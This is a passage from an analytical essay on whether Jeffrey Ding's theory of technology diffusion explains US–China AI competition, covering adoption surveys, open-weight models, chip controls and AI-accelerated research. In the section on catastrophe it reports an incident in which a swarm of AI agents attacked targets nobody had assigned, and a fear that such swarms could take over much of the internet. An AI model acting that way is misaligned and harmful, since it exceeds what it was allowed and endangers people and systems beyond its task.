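| St. Louis Fed | Americans aged 18–64 | August 2025 | Using generative AI, at work or elsewhere | 54.6% |
| Gallup | American employees | Third quarter of 2026 | Using AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | American employees | Third quarter of 2026 | Using AI at work every day | 16% |
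| Census Bureau | American businesses | Late 2026 | The business uses AI | About 25% |

The first two rows cover different groups, so the 12-point gap between them may not be a real American lead. CNNIC divides by China's whole population, including infants and the very old. China has roughly 900 million people aged 18 to 64, so if most of the 602 million users are in that range, the Chinese share could be about as high as the American one. However, CNNIC's looser definition of a user raises the Chinese figure, because it can include someone who tried a chatbot once. Similar shares of people in the two countries have probably now had some experience of generative AI.

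That is far from intensive use at work, which would do more for productivity. Even in the United States, only about a third of employees who use AI use it daily. Bick and colleagues estimated that in August 2025 American workers spent 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI. The Census figure also varies widely by industry and is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. China has no published survey with questions similar enough to these to allow a comparison, so the comparison most important to Ding's theory is missing.

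Small changes in a survey question can also have a large effect on measured AI adoption. In late 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any part of the business. The share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to about 17%. A difference of that size between two countries could therefore be due entirely to how their surveys are worded.

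Ding distrusts such surveys. In an interview with the bank UBS in mid-2026, he called it misleading to report that 90% of firms in an industry use AI, because respondents interpret the question differently and exaggerate. He prefers to look at job advertisements for people who can apply AI, and at each country's use of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

According to China's National Data Administration, daily use in China passed 30 trillion tokens in mid-2025, about 300 times the level at the start of 2024. Google alone was then processing about 980 trillion tokens a month across its products, or some 32 trillion a day, about as many as all of China. Google's count is worldwide and includes the summaries it places above search results, so it does not measure American use. Token counts also do not measure how much of this use was useful work, and Ding accepts that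 some of it is wasteful or recreational.

### Has the deficit narrowed?

In the March 2025 Sinica podcast episode *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, the host asked Ding whether strong technology companies and enthusiasm for open source might be closing the deficit. Open-source models should help, since firms can download, adapt and run them without paying for a licence. By mid-2026 Ding had not changed his overall view. He told UBS it would be "very surprising" for China to lead in spreading AI through its economy, citing its low use of cloud computing, its firms' patchy digital records and their reluctance to pay for AI subscriptions.

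The reluctance to pay is the most ambiguous of the three. A firm that runs a free Chinese model may use AI heavily while spending little on subscriptions, so low spending partly reflects low prices. But running a free model well takes skilled staff, which many buyers of the all-in-one machines lacked. Poor digital records are harder to overcome, because a model cannot help a firm manage stock or repairs it has never recorded.

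Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt, but China has since caught up. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted 470 robots for every 10,000 Chinese manufacturing workers in 2023, compared with 295 in the United States. This shows that Chinese industry can adopt an expensive technology on a huge scale within a decade. However, robots are most common in car and electronics factories, so the figure is not evidence that small firms or services have modernised.

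The deficit has therefore narrowed for individual use of AI and for factory automation. There is no good evidence that it has narrowed for small firms, cloud computing or the supply of ordinary AI engineers. For small firms and cloud computing, Ding's judgement that China is still well behind is more plausible than the opposite. Nobody has measured the size of the remaining gap with data from after 2022.

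Ding defines China's diffusion deficit by comparing the country's diffusion capacity with its own innovation capacity, so narrowing the gap with the United States would not by itself end the deficit. Chinese laboratories have improved too, and if they improve faster than ordinary Chinese firms learn to use AI, the deficit will grow even while those firms catch up with American ones. But the comparison between the two countries' firms matters more for which country will become the economic leader.

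That comparison also depends on what happens in the United States. Ding told the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026) that the Trump administration had done much more to damage the US's ability to spread AI over the coming decades than to help it. He told UBS that his main concerns are limits on foreign students and skilled immigrants and cuts to higher education, including the community colleges that train many ordinary technicians. He still thinks the United States has "a much larger margin to fail".

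## What does the theory imply for the AI race and for governing frontier models?

People who talk of an AI race usually mean that the United States and China are competing to build the most capable system, and that whoever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage. Two American publications did much to spread this view in Washington. In 2020 the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt published *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, which presented China as a full rival that was gaining ground. A year later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, warned that China could become the world leader in AI within a decade.

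In his testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) objected to this kind of evidence. The commission cited China's share of breakthrough papers and its investment in start-ups, which are measures of innovation. Allison and Schmidt emphasized China's huge number of computer science graduates without accounting for the quality of their training. Ding also noted that the committee's 2022 report on protecting American innovation used the words "innovation" or "crown jewels" more than ten times but never used "diffusion" or "adoption".

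Ding instead describes a contest over decades, which he calls a "diffusion marathon". A panel on the Sinica Podcast contrasted this with a sprint to human-level AI. In such a contest, the country that comes second in building a model can still gain more from it. Ding accepts that the pioneer has some head start, because part of the know-how behind a technology is never written down and is hard to import. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, takes the opposite view. It argues that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the two great powers, and that the best models, the most computing power and the most concentrated talent will help decide which of them dominates.

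### Frontier, home and abroad

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics distinguishes three races in the Hoover Institution interview *The US-China AI Race* (2026). The United States and China compete to build the most capable models, to spread AI through their own economies, and to get other countries to use their systems. A country can lead in one race and trail in another.

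The United States leads at the frontier, but only by seven months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' outlook for 2026. It probably also leads in domestic adoption, where Chorzempa thinks China is less advanced than many people assume. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese used AI.

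China is strongest abroad, mainly because of open-weight models. The developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, alter and run the model. The leading American laboratories mostly keep their weights private and charge for access. Munga (2026) reports in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that developers have posted more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Google's models come second with 83,000. These counts measure developers' interest better than use, since one developer can post many versions and most may have few users.

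Some Chinese companies say their real goal is widespread use. A manager at the developer MiniMax told The Washington Post (*In AI race vs US, China eyes victory in lower prices*) that the frontier meant how many people use the company's models every day. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that this goal reflects a government strategy and that Beijing favours models that are cheap, open and easy to export.

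But foreign users of Chinese models may switch to others. The Ugandan developer of Sunflower, a multilingual model, built it on Qwen and then used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller versions need less computing power, fit on phones and can handle speech, which matters where many people cannot read. Chinese developers may also stop giving away their most powerful models, as Fedasiuk (2026) expects in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*.

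Ding's theory concerns diffusion within a country, so China's success abroad does not count as a victory on his terms. A Qwen model used in a Kampala clinic raises Uganda's productivity, and it earns Alibaba little because the model is free. China may gain influence, and its firms may sell other services to the same customers, but those benefits resemble the export advantage in leading-sector theory more than Ding's mechanism. American firms can also download Qwen, so China's open models may help AI spread through the American economy.

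### What Ding would have Washington do

Ding's first advice to the Senate was to keep calm and avoid exaggerating China's abilities. He wanted Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave it technical advice from 1972 to 1995. He also asked for more support for community colleges that train AI workers, and for technology centres and field services that help small businesses adopt AI. He complained that Washington usually responds to any strategic technology by spending more on research and development.

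In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Ding writes that the United States is well placed to win at diffusion, yet its policymakers are "fixated" on stopping advanced innovations from leaking to China. He calls it self-destructive to turn away Chinese students, who enlarge the American pool of AI engineers.

Preventing leaks has become harder to reconcile with wide use, because a rival can distil a model by using it heavily and training its own on the answers. According to Brookings, Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale, though distillation probably explains only part of their progress. To prevent it entirely, American companies would have to restrict access to their best models, which would also slow adoption. The government has already tried a blunt version of such a restriction. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding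 the alarm on the next generation of AI* reports that in 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models.

Drezner doubts that politicians can act on Ding's advice. He argues that if power transitions begin decades before anyone notices them, the necessary planning is beyond the incentives of "even the most far-sighted policymakers". Ding replies that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 included long-term programmes to train scientists and engineers, but he adds that they count only if the government carries them out in full. He also says that scholars can usefully tell leaders what to avoid, and putting the findings into practice is the leaders' job.

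The CHIPS Act only partly supports Ding's case. Its supporters sold it largely as a way to compete with China in semiconductors, so its training programmes passed with the help of the race framing that he wants to replace. His point about what to avoid is stronger, because a government can leave its student visa rules alone without planning forty years ahead.

### What do chip controls slow down?

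Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations says these controls helped create the seven-month lead. It estimates that a later decision to loosen them could add two to three years' worth of growth to China's AI computing power in 2026 alone.

The chip controls slow both the training of AI models and their everyday use. They affect training first, because training a frontier model requires thousands of fast chips that work closely together, while a company can answer users' questions on many small groups of chips, including older ones. But serving users takes more computing as use grows, and agents that work on a task for hours need far more than a chatbot that gives one reply. A Chinese company with a fixed stock of chips must then choose between serving its customers and training its next model, so the controls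 hinder everyday use more as AI spreads.

Chinese developers can soften the effect through quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper equipment. They can also use Chinese chips, but in a 2023 survey of Chinese language models, Ding found 17 that relied on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three built with Chinese ones.

Ding's theory could also be used to argue for export controls, though he does not make that argument in his testimony. If wide use of AI brings economic leadership, a policy that makes everyday use expensive in China might do more for America's relative position than one that delays a Chinese frontier model by a few months. This depends on a lack of chips being what holds Chinese firms back. The hospitals that bought DeepSeek machines and left them idle had enough chips but too few skilled staff, and export controls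 would make little difference to organisations like these.

### Growth, weapons and catastrophe

Governments may pay special attention to frontier models for several reasons, and Ding's theory does not bear equally on all of them.

| Aim | What matters most | What the theory implies |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run growth | How widely the economy uses AI | A lead of a few months matters little |
| Immediate strategic effect, such as in cyber operations | Who has an ability first, and for how long | Little about a single weapon, more about whole armed forces |
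| Preventing catastrophe | How dangerous the most capable systems are, and how well people control them | Nothing about the size of the risk |

As far as economic growth is concerned, the theory weakens a common argument against safety rules, that any delay would let China win the race. Suppose that full use of AI would add one percentage point to a country's annual growth for twenty years. If safety testing delays all of this by six months, the economy ends the period about 0.5% smaller than it would have been. If AI instead diffuses poorly, so that the country uses it only half as intensively and gains half a point a year, the economy ends up more than 9% smaller, a loss almost twenty times as large as the one from the delay.

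Ding reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. He told the Senate that claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water", citing China's dependence on Western research, its censorship and its shortage of chips, among other reasons. In 2023 he and two co-authors judged that China's language models were years behind. That judgement is out of date. The gap is now months, and a long enough pause could let a Chinese laboratory take the lead at the frontier. The argument from diffusion is stronger because it does not require the United States to stay far ahead.

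Which activities the rules cover also matters. A duty to test the most capable models falls on a few companies. Rules that make every clinic or insurer seek approval before using AI would slow diffusion itself, so on Ding's theory they could reduce growth far more. This inference from his theory goes beyond his testimony.

Immediate strategic effects may not depend on wide adoption, because a state may need only a few skilled people to exploit a new ability. The Council on Foreign Relations article on Anthropic cites reports that the company placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. A seven-month lead could be valuable in such operations even if nobody else in the country used the model.

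In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and the political scientist Allan Dafoe argue from the history of electricity that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces slowly and in many ways, and that it favours countries with a strong civilian industry in that technology. Ding also points out that a military may be the first to field an advanced system and still fail to adopt it across its units. Even if both points are right, one new ability, such as finding software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, could still give its owner a large advantage for a short time.

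The theory has even less bearing on catastrophic risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had told them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Whether or not that forecast is right, a single company could cause such an accident before most businesses had adopted AI, so slow diffusion is no reason to think frontier risks are small. Wide diffusion can even add to them, since a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

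### Could AI shorten its own delay?

The comparison between six months and twenty years assumes that AI will spread at roughly the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies. It may spread faster if AI can drive its own diffusion, a possibility Wei and Solingen raise. An AI agent that could connect itself to a firm's software, tidy its records and train its staff would ease the shortage of engineers that Ding regards as the main bottleneck.

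There are signs of this in software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more useful products, and an AI laboratory is an unusually easy place to adopt AI because its staff are experts and its work is already digital. A hospital would still have to decide who is responsible for mistakes, and a factory might have to rebuild its production line.

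AI could also speed up AI research. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a fictional American company whose AI agents make its research faster and faster until they produce superhuman AI in 2027. In this scenario, a lead of a few months matters a great deal because the leader can use its better models to help build the next ones.

There is now evidence of an acceleration. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and it tentatively attributes around 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent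 further acceleration over the next year. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the full case.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress in capability comes from more computing power for training and from better software:

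capability growth = growth in training compute + growth in software efficiency

Suppose software and computing power each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power grows no faster, doubling the total from two units to four requires three from software, so software progress has to triple. If software used to supply two-thirds of the total, its progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows a range of two to three times and assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Under that assumption, the pace of software progress depends on the square root of labour, so AI must have multiplied the researchers' effective labour by four to nine. Her rough final figure is ten, because faster progress uses up the easiest ideas sooner.

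This calculation magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If software and computing power contribute equally, and we don't allow for ideas running out, a speed-up of 1.1 requires only about 1.4 times the labour, while one of 2.9 requires about 23 times. The result is therefore a reason to take compounding seriously, but a poor guide to how far it has gone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more confident and puts the acceleration several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

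Faster research makes a lead of a given length matter more. If progress doubles in speed, a country seven months behind has as much ground to make up as one fourteen months behind at the old pace. It stays seven months behind if its own laboratories speed up equally. If it has too few chips to run many AI systems as researchers, it may fall further behind each year, and Ding's reassurance about small leads would no longer hold.

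The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the main reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and changing how people work. Organisations, laws and habits slow these later stages, especially where mistakes can kill. METR measured only progress in the models, so AI research could be accelerating rapidly while the economy adopts the results slowly.

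Productivity statistics should eventually show how quickly the economy is changing. American output per hour has grown by about 2% a year on average since the Second World War, so a general boom would mean several years well above that rate. But growth near 2% in the early years would not settle the dispute, because Ding's theory predicts a slow start, and in *AI 2027* the laboratories accelerate before the rest of the economy does.

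### Slowing down and sharing safety methods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the laboratories. The laws would also limit how fast AI may improve itself and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone who accepts Ding's theory could support most of these measures without sharing that belief, since slowing the frontier need not reduce growth much. But if AI research compounds as Cotra describes, a country that slowed down alone would take a much larger risk, and an agreement with China would matter more.

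In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

In separate work, Ding has studied how rivals cooperate on nuclear safety. In the early 1960s, American officials told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Safer Soviet weapons also made the United States safer. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Ding argues that such help depends partly on how complex the technology is. Engineers can explain a simple idea in a conversation, but sharing a complex system takes long and detailed contact, which requires trust and may expose secrets.

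The same distinction probably applies to AI. Two governments can tell each other about an accident without revealing how a model works. Methods for making a model safe are harder to share, because some of them also make it more useful. By September 2026, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the American and Chinese leaders' meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The White House then took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is the easier kind of cooperation. The Washington think tank IFP wants the new US–China dialogue to add joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and preparations to verify that both sides follow them. Verification would probably require inspectors to learn something about each country's chips and training methods, and neither government has yet shown that it would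 allow this.
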